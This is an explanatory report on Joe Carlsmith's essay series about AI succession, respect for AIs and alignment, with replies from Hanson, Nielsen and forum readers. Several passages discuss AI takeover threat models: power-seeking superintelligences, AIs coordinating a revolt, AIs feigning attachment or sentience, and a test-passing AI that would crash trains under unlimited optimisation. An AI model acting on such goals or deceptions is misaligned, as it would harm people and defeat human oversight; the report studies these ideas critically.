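# Joe Carlsmith's "Otherness and control in the age of AGI": AI successors, respect and alignment

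## The essay series and the question it asks

*Otherness and control in the age of AGI* is a series of ten essays that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in the first half of 2024. It is about how agents with different values should treat one another, and when it is right to seek power or to share it. Carlsmith returns to these old questions because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can do, and the fear that such AI might escape human control and kill or disempower everyone. People with this fear generally want a say in what AIs will value. The essays are largely about how far that wish is justified, given that the AIs might themselves deserve respect.

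Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford. According to the short biography Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*, he wrote reports on power-seeking AI and on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training. He did that work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which he joined full-time in 2019. He came to lead the team that examined its basic beliefs about AI. He still worked there when the essays came out, but *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) explains that he did most of the writing on his website outside working hours. That post announced his move, in November 2025, to Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In a talk at Yale Law School, posted as *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026), he said that he had helped write Claude's constitution, the document describing the character and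 values that Anthropic wants Claude to have. His job now includes helping to shape an AI's values, a practice whose ethics worried him in 2024. He wrote the essays before he took that job, and he speaks only for himself in them.

### Some terms

The essays make most sense to readers who already know the debate about AI risk. In that debate, alignment means making AI systems have the values, or show the behaviour, that their makers intend. In a lecture on the series at Stanford in October 2024, Carlsmith said the traditional reasoning for alignment is that the future goes where the agents in it steer, so if AIs will do much of the steering, anyone who wants a good future needs the AIs to share their values.

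The stock example of failure is the paperclipper, an imagined, enormously powerful AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Carlsmith asked the Stanford students to picture every possible arrangement of the matter in the room. A few would be good, such as happy people, and a few would be bad, but most would be blank, and paperclips stand for the blank ones. In a wider sense, a paperclipper is any agent whose ideal world would be worthless to you, so whether an agent counts as one depends on whose values are used to judge it. Carlsmith considers whether the values of future humans might drift so far that those humans would be paperclippers to us.

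Some writers accept or even welcome AI succession, the passing of control over the future from humans to AIs. One of them, the economist Robin Hanson, accuses people worried about AI of "othering" the machines, that is, of fearing them and wanting to control them merely because they are different.

Carlsmith contributes the terms "yang" and "yin" to the debate, taking them from Chinese cosmology and admitting that he ignores much of their traditional meaning. He uses "yang" for what is active and controlling, and "yin" for what is receptive and lets go. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, he connects yin with trust, because if you care how something turns out and still leave it alone, you are relying on something other than yourself to make it turn out well. He counts prayer as yin, and also weighing evidence honestly, because you have to let the world be however it is without pushing towards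 the answer you want. He doesn't use either word as praise or blame. Carlsmith says at the start of the last essay, *Loving a world you don't trust* (2024), that much of the series is about yang going wrong, but he also defends some kinds of yang there.

### The ten essays

The essays came out unevenly. The dates in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Joe Carlsmith Audio*, a catalogue of his recorded readings, run from 2 January 2024 for the first to June for the last, with two in March. The sixth was already online by 16 January. In order, and going mostly by the summary that Carlsmith wrote for the whole, they are:

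1. *Gentleness and the artificial Other* is about approaching animals, aliens and AIs with care, and about the chance of dying in the attempt.
2. *Deep atheism and AI risk* concerns a fundamental mistrust of both nature and intelligence as sources of goodness, which Carlsmith finds in Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did much to popularise AI risk.
3. In *When "yang" goes wrong*, Carlsmith looks at how that mistrust can lead to a wish for extreme control over the universe, and at why people have learned to be wary of such wishes.
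4. *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* is his examination of Hanson's charge, parts of which he finds implausible, though he thinks Hanson has noticed a real discomfort.
5. In *An even deeper atheism* he turns the mistrust on humans, since slight differences in values might matter enormously once somebody optimises the whole universe for them.
6. *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is the paperclipper's nickname) is about the niceness, tolerance and respect for boundaries with which humans already handle differences in values.
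7. *On the abolition of man* is a reply, mostly a critical one, to C. S. Lewis's argument that people who deny objective morality can only influence the values of later generations as tyrants.
8. *On green* is about an outlook of humility, respect for nature and joy in what one does not control, which Carlsmith labels with a colour from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*.
9. *On attunement* concerns a receptivity to meaning in the world that Carlsmith distinguishes from ordinary knowledge and relies on in his own ethics.
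10. In *Loving a world you don't trust* he gives yang its due and tries to settle how much of deep atheism he accepts.

Carlsmith hoped people could read each essay more or less on its own. The series has no single thesis, and he told the Stanford students that even someone who had read all of it might not know what it was about. He called it a meditation and an exploration. He wanted readers to notice the philosophical assumptions underlying talk about AI, so that they could choose among them deliberately.

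### A second species

The first essay opens with what Carlsmith considers the most succinct argument for AI risk. The premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans, and the conclusion is "That's scary." When he has only two sentences to explain the risk, he often says something like this, or that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans.

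He immediately adds that this is "very far from airtight logic". The premise doesn't specify what the second species would want, and a stronger neighbour is a danger if its aims conflict with yours and you can't stop it. Carlsmith roughly fills this gap in a footnote, saying that if superintelligent AIs end up with goals that conflict with human interests, humans won't be able to stop them. The argument then depends on whether AIs would end up with such goals. The comparison with species gives little help in judging that, because humans build AIs, whereas chimpanzees did not design humans. (Carlsmith makes the same point about a popular variant in which aliens are on their way to earth, noting that we get to build these aliens.) Whether the builders can give an AI the goals they intend is a technical question that no analogy will settle. Carlsmith calls the argument an intuition pump, a scenario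 meant to draw out a gut response. That response seems a reasonable starting point, since making something more powerful than yourself ought to call for some care.

Carlsmith is bothered by how much the picture leaves out. It is a story of conflict between species, in which the newcomer appears as a threat and a competitor that might have power over you. He thinks the threat is real, but he also thinks that meeting a new kind of mind would be astonishing, and he wishes it could be more a time for wonder and dialogue.

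### Two meanings of "Other"

Carlsmith uses "Other", with a capital letter, to mean whatever lies beyond oneself and pushes back, such as nature, a partner or a friend. It is the opposite of solipsism, the belief that only one's own mind exists. He explicitly sets aside another meaning, the member of an out-group whom people fear or oppress, which is what Hanson has in mind when he complains of othering. The second essay connects the Other to control. If the self is the will, then the Other is what lies beyond the will, and one has to be at least partly yin towards it.

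This second meaning creates a problem for alignment. By Carlsmith's measure, an AI would hardly be an Other if its makers had fixed its every wish. The problem comes from the makers deciding what the AI wants. Shared values alone would not cause it, because a friend who happens to share your values is still a separate person.

Most talk about AI treats it as a tool or a competitor, and Carlsmith thinks those words call up power and fear. He wants to add "fellow creature", which more readily calls up care, respect and curiosity. The phrase is deliberately less technical than "sentient being" or "moral patient" (a being whose interests count morally), and he means it to apply before anyone has settled whether an AI is either of those. However much we differ from an alien or an AI, we share a reality that none of us made, and he thinks this is enough for "at least a seed of sympathy". He remarks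 that once you think of something as a fellow creature, "tool" looks actively wrong. He doesn't say this about "competitor", which is compatible with "fellow creature" because creatures often compete.

Carlsmith remembers using GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and wanting to ask it, gently, what it was. He reacted similarly to Sydney, the unruly first version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told people that it wanted to be alive. By then, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was widely seen as gullible for declaring one of his company's chatbots sentient. Carlsmith agrees that a chatbot is not like a human, but he objects when people conclude that it is "just" a machine or "just" statistics, as if that made it as familiar as a calculator. He thinks the word "just" usually expresses boredom more than a theory of what the thing is.

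That is a fair point against the deflationary habit, but it doesn't help much in working out what we owe an AI. Carlsmith had the same feeling when he looked at some tiny translucent sea creatures in an aquarium, and he admits he is so confused about consciousness that he isn't sure the feeling was about consciousness at all. If someone can feel this way equally about a jellyfish and GPT-3, we can't use the feeling to determine which of them has interests. "Fellow creature" is better taken as an attitude to adopt while we don't yet know the facts, and Carlsmith says he won't discuss the consciousness or political status of AIs in any depth.

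### The octopus and the bears

Two documentaries show the rewards and risks of this attitude. In *My Octopus Teacher*, a burnt-out filmmaker, Craig Foster, dives every day in a kelp forest off South Africa and keeps visiting one octopus. She is wary, but one day he moves his hand slightly towards her and she reaches out to touch it. In time she rides on his hand and lets him stroke her as she sits on his chest. She lives for only about a year, and he watches her die. Carlsmith admires how softly Foster approaches her.

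Timothy Treadwell, the subject of Werner Herzog's *Grizzly Man*, wanted the same sort of encounter with bears. He spent thirteen summers among them in a national park in Alaska, petting them, talking to them and filming them for hundreds of hours. He refused to put an electric fence around his camp, and he refused to use bear spray after doing so once and regretting it. In 2003 one of the bears killed and ate him and his girlfriend. A man who helped clean up the site thought Treadwell had treated the bears like people in bear costumes. Herzog looked through the footage and saw "a half-bored interest in food" in the bears' faces, but no kinship.

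The two films show gentleness under different conditions, so they shouldn't be read as an experiment in which it worked once and failed once. As Carlsmith points out, Foster had little to fear from an octopus because he was the stronger party throughout. His story shows what gentleness is worth when it's safe. Treadwell's shows that gentleness gives no protection against a dangerous animal, and that years of being tolerated are weak evidence of being liked. Neither film includes a being that is both stronger than a human and friendly. Carlsmith takes his example of one from fiction, the aliens of *Arrival*, which is no evidence about real ones.

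Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to look for a fellow creature in the bears, because bears are fellow creatures and strong candidates for moral patients too. Treadwell's error was to assume that the bears would care about him in return. Herzog makes the opposite mistake by treating the bears as blank and machine-like. Carlsmith sees the same habit in talk of paperclippers, which encourages people to imagine that a factory is killing them. That may be accurate, but a powerful agent with alien goals might also be conscious, and the fact that it is killing you doesn't settle whether it is. Similarly, you may have to fight enemy soldiers even though they have fears and families.

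Whether a being deserves care and whether it is dangerous are separate questions. Carlsmith said in the lecture that AIs may be worthy of respect and may even be moral patients, but "they can also just kill you brutally the way a bear can".

Both questions are harder with AIs. Bears don't pretend, but Carlsmith notes that people train AIs to seem human, and that AIs may have reasons to appear more sentient, or more attached to us, than they are. The behaviour that stirs our sympathy is therefore poor evidence on either question. Precautions also raise more serious ethical problems with AIs. Treadwell could have loved the bears and still used an electric fence, which would have done them almost no harm. Alignment, however, changes what the AI wants, and Carlsmith said at Stanford that people would find much of today's AI training ethically repugnant if anyone did it to humans. The bear example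 supports taking precautions, but it doesn't show how much alignment is acceptable.

### Carlsmith's caveats

Carlsmith attached several warnings to the series. He thinks we are probably living in the age of AGI, but allows that we may not be. He examines one strand of thought about AI risk, which he associates above all with Yudkowsky, and he does not want readers to mistake their opinion of Yudkowsky for an opinion about the danger. People can worry about AI killing everyone without sharing that philosophy. He gives fundamentalist Christians and deep ecologists as examples, and a solipsist might also object to being killed.

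Carlsmith is most uneasy about the philosophy itself. He told the Stanford students that much of the problem is the technical work of building AI systems, understanding them and predicting what they will do. He finds philosophy more fun and less gnarly, and fears that it can become "distracting candy" for people who would rather not face the technical part. He knows it is somewhat ironic to introduce ten philosophical essays with this warning. The essays bear on how to regard AIs and how much control to want, but they contain no estimate of how likely an AI is to attempt a takeover, and they aren't evidence for one.

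Carlsmith also warns against rejecting a claim because of how people might use it. For example, someone might hear that advanced AI could kill everyone, notice that this belief might be used to justify a frightening grab for power, and conclude that it is false. Carlsmith finds this reasoning strangely tempting, and his own alarm about the grab for power is a large part of why he wrote the series. But a true claim can have uses that we dislike, and whether AIs are dangerous depends on the AIs. He applies the same rule to his own hopes. He told the students that he would really like there to be a perfectly good God underneath everything, but that he doesn't think there is one.

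## Yudkowsky's distrust of nature and intelligence, and why it leads to a wish for control

In the second essay, Carlsmith compares Yudkowsky's deep atheism, his mistrust of both nature and intelligence, to Herzog's view of Treadwell's bears. Carlsmith conveys the idea through examples rather than a strict definition, and he finds some steps in the reasoning much firmer than others.

### No good mind underneath

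Carlsmith uses "shallow atheism" to mean denying that an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God exists, and he is an atheist in this sense himself. He thinks the simplest objection to such a God is the suffering of wild animals, since nobody's free will explains why a deer burned in a forest fire millions of years ago.

Yudkowsky gives his own examples, such as old elephants that starve when their last teeth fall out. He also writes about biologists who hoped that predators would evolve to restrain their own breeding. According to Yudkowsky, when Michael Wade selected beetles for small populations, the adults began eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. Carlsmith looked at Wade's paper and didn't see this result. A reader who went through it more closely found that some of the small populations did become more cannibalistic than the controls, while others developed slowly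 or laid fewer eggs. The reader found nothing about female larvae. This correction barely weakens the case for nature's indifference, but it shows that people can be too quick to believe grim stories as well as comforting ones.

Yudkowsky's deep atheism also includes a refusal to rely on parents, teachers, traditions or institutions. He grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family, and rejecting its religion broke his trust in the sanity of the people around him. He thinks nobody starts growing as a rationalist until that trust breaks. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky confuses accepting that something might be bad with distrusting it. Anyone who wants to see things as they are has to accept that reality might be horrible, because wishing is not evidence, but this is no reason to distrust anything in particular. You can look honestly at your parents or your government and find them reliable, and constant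 vigilance has drawbacks that the mere possibility of danger doesn't justify. How much to trust something is mainly an empirical question. Carlsmith finds Yudkowsky's writing most powerful on death (Yudkowsky's brother died at nineteen) and less compelling on which institutions are competent.

### Worthless by default

Carlsmith suspects that an assumption about probability also contributes to the pessimism. If a good God had made everything, you could expect any given thing to be good in some way, even if you couldn't see how. Without God, nothing connects what exists to what is good. Goodness then looks like a rather particular way for matter to be arranged, as a sandcastle is a particular arrangement of sand, so before looking at a thing, you should bet that it isn't good. You should also bet that it isn't actively bad, since that is equally particular. That leaves arrangements that are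 neither good nor bad, which paperclips represent.

Carlsmith calls this "far from a rigorous argument". It depends on your ethics, because someone who mainly wants there to be no suffering will be content with most arrangements of sand. Evidence can also quickly overwhelm a starting guess. Most arrangements of atoms aren't a car, for example, but Carlsmith can point to his car. The guess is therefore little help in judging the nature we can observe. It matters more for futures that nobody has seen, because we have less evidence about them.

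Michael Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, also sees the universe as indifferent but is more optimistic. He doesn't think the laws of physics look friendly, but he finds it astonishing that they let tiny systems such as humans do mathematics, understand their surroundings and make a small region safe. He calls this optimistic cosmism. It is compatible with Carlsmith's starting guess, since good arrangements can be rare and still be within our reach. Nielsen admits that the prospect of superintelligent AI is testing his optimism. He connects it with Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which is roughly that many civilisations will come across a technology that destroys them, along with any safe region they have made.

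Nielsen also sees a problem with the name, because someone who believed in an evil God would be a deep atheist without being an atheist. He thinks it would take a lot of work to turn deep atheism into a scientific question, since friendliness and hostility may mean little outside a few animal species. One of Carlsmith's readers complained that trust and distrust are both social emotions, so distrusting nature still treats it as a person. This is a fair criticism of the rhetoric, in which nature is a mother who eats her babies. But the distrust can be restated without personifying nature, as a low expectation that things will turn out well if we leave them alone.

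### Why intelligence doesn't help

Yudkowsky has enormous confidence in what intelligence can do, but he doesn't expect it to make an agent's goals good. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and goals can vary independently, so an extremely smart agent could want almost anything. Through reasoning, an agent can learn new facts, spot a bad argument or discover something about its own psychology. But in the view Carlsmith attributes to Yudkowsky, reasoning can't create a value from nothing, and an agent can override one value only for the sake of another it already had.

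This distrust rests on moral anti-realism, the view that no moral truths hold independently of what agents value. Carlsmith argues mainly against philosophers who believe in moral truths outside the natural world, and he asks how anyone could find out about them. If these truths have no effect on nature, then our moral intuitions come from nature alone, and we have no more reason than a paperclipper to think that ours are correct. If reason gives us access to them, then AIs and aliens should come to agree with us about morality, as we expect them to agree about mathematics. A sufficiently smart paperclipper would then reason its way to the moral truths and stop making paperclips, and its developers wouldn't need to train it on human feedback.

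Most realists would probably accept that an AI could know what is good and not care, much as people agree that they should give to charity and then don't. This view implies nearly the same danger from AI as Yudkowsky's. So orthogonality doesn't require anti-realism, and a realist can be just as worried about paperclippers.

A reviewer who reread the essay two years later for the forum LessWrong thought Carlsmith had picked a weak form of moral realism. The reviewer suggested that moral claims might be more like mathematics. Any advanced reasoner would probably arrive at something equivalent to the natural numbers, and some moral principles might attract different minds in the same way. The reviewer didn't think this would solve AI risk. They also doubted that argument could ever settle whether deep atheism is true, because people's sense of what reality is like depends on much that they can't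 put into words.

In the third essay, Carlsmith says that he too is sceptical of moral realism, tries to face hard truths and is concerned about AI. He finds Yudkowsky's outlook more compelling than many alternatives. Still, he is drawn to realism, because his deepest moral experiences seem to him like perceptions of something already there.

Yudkowsky does trust one thing, the human heart ("heart" is Carlsmith's word for an agent's basic values). Nature doesn't care about us, but it happened to produce creatures who care about love, friendship and pleasure. Yudkowsky concludes that a future without detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth".

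### The Gardener

Someone who thinks only human hearts can make the future good will not want to leave the future to anything else. Carlsmith's example is *Meditations on Moloch*, an influential essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch is Alexander's name for uncoordinated competition. Whoever sacrifices something valuable to gain power becomes more likely to win, so competition gradually eliminates art, love and everything else that doesn't help the winners. Alexander's remedy is to install "a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values".

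Alexander acknowledges that central control risks a Stalin, but writes that without it everyone stays stuck in destructive competition. He calls the choice really hard, but ends up choosing the Gardener. Yudkowsky often seems willing to run a similar risk. He thinks the only way to save humanity is for somebody to use AI to stop everyone else from building AI that would destroy the world. His example of how much power this would take is burning all the GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. Carlsmith asks what else a person with that much power could do.

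He doesn't rule out that a threat could justify such a step. His doubts are mostly about the facts, since we don't know how much of a competitive disadvantage goodness is or how much coordination to expect from minds smarter than ours. Even Alexander wavers, and describes goodness as a god whose enemies have a surprising number of accidents.

Carlsmith is more interested in how naturally the wish to rule follows from the philosophy. In a simplified version of Yudkowsky's picture, an agent is just a heart plus some amount of power. More power helps with nearly any goal, so nearly every smart agent would like to run the universe if it could do so easily enough. Humans and paperclippers then have the same structure. Yudkowsky says he wants to "eat the galaxies" and turn them into living beings who look about themselves with wonder. A paperclipper wants the same galaxies for paperclips. The words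 "grabby" and "relentless" describe both ambitions, so the only objection left is that the paperclipper has the wrong heart.

Advanced technology also weakens an ordinary argument for restraint. You might let Lincoln be president because he is wiser than you. But if you could both use that technology to become as wise as you liked, you would differ only in your values, and you would probably prefer your own.

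Carlsmith thinks this simplified picture leaves out a lot. An agent that needs few resources, or cares only about the near future, gains little by ruling the universe. Being willing to accept power that comes legitimately and without moral compromise is very different from trying to become a dictator. He calls the idea that nearly all smart agents will seek power in dangerous ways "one of the weaker bits of the AI risk story". Its weakness is a key source of hope for him, although he finds the overall risk disturbingly high.

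### How fragile is value?

Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile makes it harder to want humans to steer the future while being relaxed about which humans do so, or about their exact values. He argues that human value has several dimensions, and that losing even one can ruin everything. Without boredom, for instance, the future might consist of one perfect experience repeated forever. Without the wish for contact with reality, people might spend eternity in experience machines, which simulate a wonderful life. At times he suggests that almost any small change to a definition of happiness would have similar results.

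Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk, objects that these mistakes are rather unusual. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, so you could equally call human faces fragile, but AI systems that learn to generate faces almost never leave out the nose.

The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has seen is extremal Goodhart. It is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Two sets of values may agree closely in the situations people normally meet, but diverge in the far larger range that a very powerful optimiser searches. If they do, the world that scores highest on the slightly wrong values is no better, by the right values, than a world picked at random.

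An example invented for this report shows how this can happen. Value system A multiplies the number of people by the variety in their lives, scored from 0 to 1. System B only counts people. The last column shows a variant of A that adds the two quantities instead.

| World | A: people × variety | B: people | Variant: people + variety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 people, variety 0.9 | 90 | 100 | 100.9 |
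| 50 people, variety 0.8 | 40 | 50 | 50.8 |
| A trillion people, variety 0 | 0 | A trillion | A trillion |

A and B agree on an everyday choice between 100 people and 50. But suppose variety uses up resources that could support more people. An agent with B's values and unlimited power would devote no resources to variety, and its ideal world would score zero on A. The score would not be zero if A added the two quantities instead of multiplying them, or if B's ideal world kept even a little variety, since a trillion people with a variety of 0.01 would score ten billion on A. So the claim depends on the form of the values and on whether the optimiser reduces the neglected quantity to zero.

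Mathematical results on Goodhart's law also depend on conditions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect depends critically on the gap between the true goal and the measure. If very large gaps are rare but not vanishingly rare, pushing the measure up can harm the goal. Their proof treated the goal and the gap as independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption and found that the nature of the effect stays the same when extreme values of both the goal and the gap are very unlikely.

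*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), by Leo Cymbalista, Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and a colleague at Dovetail Research, is closer to the AI case. The team imagines researchers who train an AI until its values pass a test of similarity to human values, then let it optimise without limit. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the work, includes a railway example. An AI controls two switches, which gives four possible settings. Humans score three of them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and score the fourth, which causes a crash, 0. The AI gives the first three the same scores but gives the crash a 1. It passes any test that tolerates one disagreement in four, but it will crash the trains if it optimises hard enough.

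It also isn't enough for the AI to value everything that humans value, because it may balance those values differently. For example, a restaurant AI could care about both meals served and customer satisfaction but end up sacrificing satisfaction completely. The team proved that disastrous values can pass its tests, but it did not estimate how often training would produce them, and it concedes that one of its main constructions is "not particularly natural". The proofs are a good reason not to give unlimited power to an AI that has only passed a test, but they don't show that a nearly aligned AI would probably ruin everything.

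Carlsmith leaves open in the series whether fragility is true. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he suggests that AIs with alien motivations might still behave safely, just as image classifiers are reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no human would make. He is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky, but he still thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on alien motivations to stop a smarter-than-human AI from seeking power over people.

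### Is everyone a paperclipper?

In the fifth essay Carlsmith supposes that value is as fragile as the strong version of the claim implies, and asks what follows for people. He has roughly these premises in mind:

1. Smart enough agents seek power by default.
2. After AGI, some agent will optimise the universe extremely hard for its own values.
3. Under optimisation that extreme, even a small difference in values makes the result worthless.
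4. Thinking things through won't remove the differences, because no moral truth pulls different agents towards the same answer.

These premises apply to humans as well as machines. Hanson had already pointed out that the values of future humans may drift far from ours, and the premises extend that worry to humans alive now. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with life in an experience machine. If they would still think so on reflection, they are in effect paperclippers by Yudkowsky's standards.

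Scott Alexander compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area, which share a track through the middle of the network and then split toward opposite corners. Giving to charity is good under nearly every theory. But a classical utilitarian with unlimited power would fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian, who cares only about preventing suffering, might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians who defined pleasure slightly differently would each regard the other's universe as a waste. Selfishness makes agreement harder still, since Bob and Sally each want good things for themselves.

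Yudkowsky's explanation of why AIs would go wrong also fits people uncomfortably well. He says reality corrects a mind's false beliefs but doesn't "hit back" in the same way against bad values. Nate Soares, of the research institute Yudkowsky founded, expects the first AI minds to be messy tangles whose final goals depend on how they happen to resolve their inner conflicts. Carlsmith replies that human minds are messy tangles too.

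The argument also applies to your future self. Reading a book, falling in love or even getting indigestion might change your values slightly but permanently. On these premises, your later self would then be a paperclipper to you, and the only safe dictator would be you at this moment.

Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and says that "this isn't Yudkowsky's view". But he thinks the premises tend towards calling more and more agents misaligned. In the next essay he explains that calling agents misaligned means not trusting them to optimise the universe hard for the values they would hold on reflection. Weakening any of the premises could stop this tendency, and he thinks all of them are open to question. One could also claim that most humans would converge on similar values if they reflected properly. He calls that a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", and notes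 that people who accuse believers of wishful thinking should be wary of it. He guesses that plenty of humans would do far better than paperclips. He has since written that he expects small variations on a single person to end up with the same values in many cases, which would mean that most later selves don't count as misaligned.

### Replies from readers

Matthew Barnett, commenting on *An even deeper atheism*, argued that something must be wrong with the reasoning if it also counts against having more people. If humans really have different values, every birth adds someone with values unlike yours and reduces your share of power. By that logic, you should selfishly prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion. Barnett thinks this is clearly mistaken, since a larger population brings more innovation and trade and makes most people richer. He sees no reason to treat AIs differently,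 provided they aren't warlike, fit into human society and don't band together against us.

Another reader answered that Carlsmith was writing about what people would do as dictators of the universe, whereas population growth happens in ordinary life, where people's concerns overlap (hardly anyone wants to remove the oxygen from the air) and most people care about each other to some extent. Barnett replied that the world runs mostly on self-interest, and that selfish people still obey laws and trade. The reader's answer does save Carlsmith's argument, which is about unlimited power. But Barnett's point is still a good objection to anyone who concludes that an agent makes the world worse by existing because it would make a terrible dictator. Whether AIs would be like new neighbours or like dictators depends on how much power they end up with.

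Another reply challenges the premise about small differences. People usually want, in part, for others to get what they want. If your values include this concern for mine, then optimising hard for yours will also serve mine, however much our tastes differ. In the invented example, an agent with B's values would keep some variety if it also cared about what people with A's values wanted. This seems the most promising reply, because it doesn't require everyone to converge on one morality. The reader who proposed it admitted that such concern for others might not survive reflection in everybody, but thought it at least plausible that it would in the right person.

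One commenter distrusted even their present self, because power corrupts and they didn't know how to reflect safely except among peers with roughly equal power. If that is right, making yourself dictator would damage the values you wanted to protect, and the extreme atheist Carlsmith describes, who still trusts only their own heart, has no more reason to trust it than anyone else's.

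## Hanson's and Sutton's case for accepting AI successors, and Carlsmith's replies

Robin Hanson doesn't think the drift in human values is a reason for anyone to take control of the future. He thinks that if we can live with descendants very different from us, we can live with AIs too. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argues for accepting AI succession largely on the grounds that nobody can prevent it. Carlsmith answers Hanson at length in his fourth essay. He doesn't mention Sutton in the main text of the first five essays, or anywhere in the sixth or tenth, so the comparisons with Sutton below are not Carlsmith's.

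### Hanson's charge

Hanson generally thinks people are too afraid of new technology. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he writes that the world would be better overall if we hadn't held back nuclear energy and genetic engineering, even with a few more accidents. He regards AIs as our descendants and wants us to free them to choose what they become.

Hanson had complained of othering a few months earlier, in his Quillette article *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). He argues that frightened people often unite against what they fear by calling it dangerously different, and that people have long singled out groups for suspicion, exclusion or domination. Most people now say they disapprove of this, even towards animals, yet he thinks it is becoming respectable to treat AIs this way. He blames prejudice against metal minds and a fear of change that is stronger because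 we know so little about future AIs.

Hanson then goes through the fears as an economist. He argues that companies and their customers roughly choose the values that AIs act on, and can test those values in unusual situations. In a mild revolt, AIs might take only ownership of themselves. Because AIs are easy to copy, he expects their wages to stay near subsistence, so humans would lose little and could live well on their other assets. His Twitter followers most feared a single AI that suddenly improves itself enormously while its goals change without its owners noticing. He puts the chance of that at much less than one per cent.

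In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith quotes harsher remarks in which Hanson calls "hate" and "intolerance" fair words for the attitude of people who want to control AIs for being different. Carlsmith first corrects some misunderstandings, noting that Yudkowsky and those who think like him are generally happy to care about AIs' welfare and don't mind that AIs run on silicon. Carlsmith also argues that some differences justify fear. If Bob likes murdering people, it's reasonable to keep power away from him. And every ethical view excludes some things from moral concern, since it has to explain why you may own a laptop but not a slave.

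Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument roughly like this:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely to kill, steal and overthrow governments, and more likely to have values that would make the future nearly worthless.
2. Neither of these expectations is true.
3. So the extra fear is arbitrary partiality towards one's own group.

Carlsmith focuses almost entirely on the second step. Even if that step is true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because people can be honestly mistaken about what AIs will do. Hanson's argument also requires that prejudice cause the mistake.

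### Will AIs be like us?

Hanson expects AIs to think and act roughly like humans, because their makers will want them to fit into jobs and social roles that humans created for each other. He also expects laws and social pressure to restrain AIs as they restrain us. Carlsmith thinks Hanson doesn't argue for this enough. An AI that does well in the human economy has to behave acceptably at work, but its values may still differ from ours where it matters most, as in the railway example.

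Carlsmith also doubts that the law would keep protecting humans if AIs held most of the hard power (the ability to use force). Laws usually bind people because someone stronger enforces them. The same problem leaves a gap in Hanson's economics, because humans can live on their assets only while the AIs respect their property.

Even if AIs obeyed the law perfectly, their values could still be a problem. In the sixth essay, Carlsmith separates the worry that AIs will kill people and seize power from the worry that their values will steer civilisation towards a worthless future. In a footnote, he imagines a world a little like the one in Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where computer emulations of human brains run the economy. In Carlsmith's version, every sentient being eventually dies, loses its property or loses out to competitors, all legally.

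Carlsmith complains that Hanson tends not to say how alien is too alien. He takes Hanson to believe that even unrestrained competition would lead to a varied and interesting world with some legacies of the present, and asks whether a variety of office supplies would be much better than paperclips. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Frank Lantz reports a conversation in which Katja Grace pressed Hanson on a similar point. She didn't mind if her tastes in food changed, but she wanted to keep her deeper values about what the world should be like. Hanson asked for an example of a change that worried her, and she suggested AIs that just want to make a profit. He answered that people already want profit. That answer overlooks the word "just", because people who want profit also want other things, which they spend the profit on.

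### Would AIs act together?

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought he had missed part of Hanson's case, which is that Hanson also rejects the assumption that AIs would form one coalition against humans. Smart people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they united, but they don't, because they have different interests and little sense of belonging to a group called "smart people". The commenter expected future conflicts to divide AIs from each other as well as from humans.

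If so, many stories about an AI takeover are too simple. The commenter's example was a story by Ajeya Cotra, another writer on AI risk, in which "Alex" names both one copy of an AI and all the copies together. AIs planning a revolt would have to tell other AIs, any of which might expose the plan. An AI trained to catch deception would have no particular reason to side with a deceptive one just because both are AIs.

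Another reader replied that this assumes we already have many reliably aligned AIs. Without them, the reader thought, the result could look much the same to us even if AIs failed to unite. The commenter's argument doesn't strictly need aligned AIs, since rivals with bad goals can also betray each other. But the reader is right that disunity among AIs doesn't by itself protect humans. Several competing groups of AIs could together take everything humans need, much as rival empires have done to people whose land they wanted.

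The comparison with smart people is also weaker for copies of one AI. Clever humans usually want money and status for themselves, whereas two copies of a paperclipper would both want paperclips and wouldn't care much which of them made them. So the objection is a good reason to ask how similar the goals of different AIs will be, and it makes a unified takeover look less inevitable. But it does little to answer the worry that AIs will gradually steer the future somewhere worthless, since they could do that without conspiring.

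### The ancient Greeks

Carlsmith is more interested in Hanson's claim that future humans will be unlike us. Human values have changed dramatically, mainly, Hanson thinks, because of competition, chance, and economic and technological change, while reasoning contributed little. He expects this to continue and intensify even without AI, until our descendants have values very different from ours. He asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them.

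Carlsmith replies that our gladness is a bad test, because nearly everyone is glad that the process that created them didn't create someone with different values. If we accidentally filled the future with beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad we hadn't interfered. He thinks we should ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, once they had understood our values and reflected on them.

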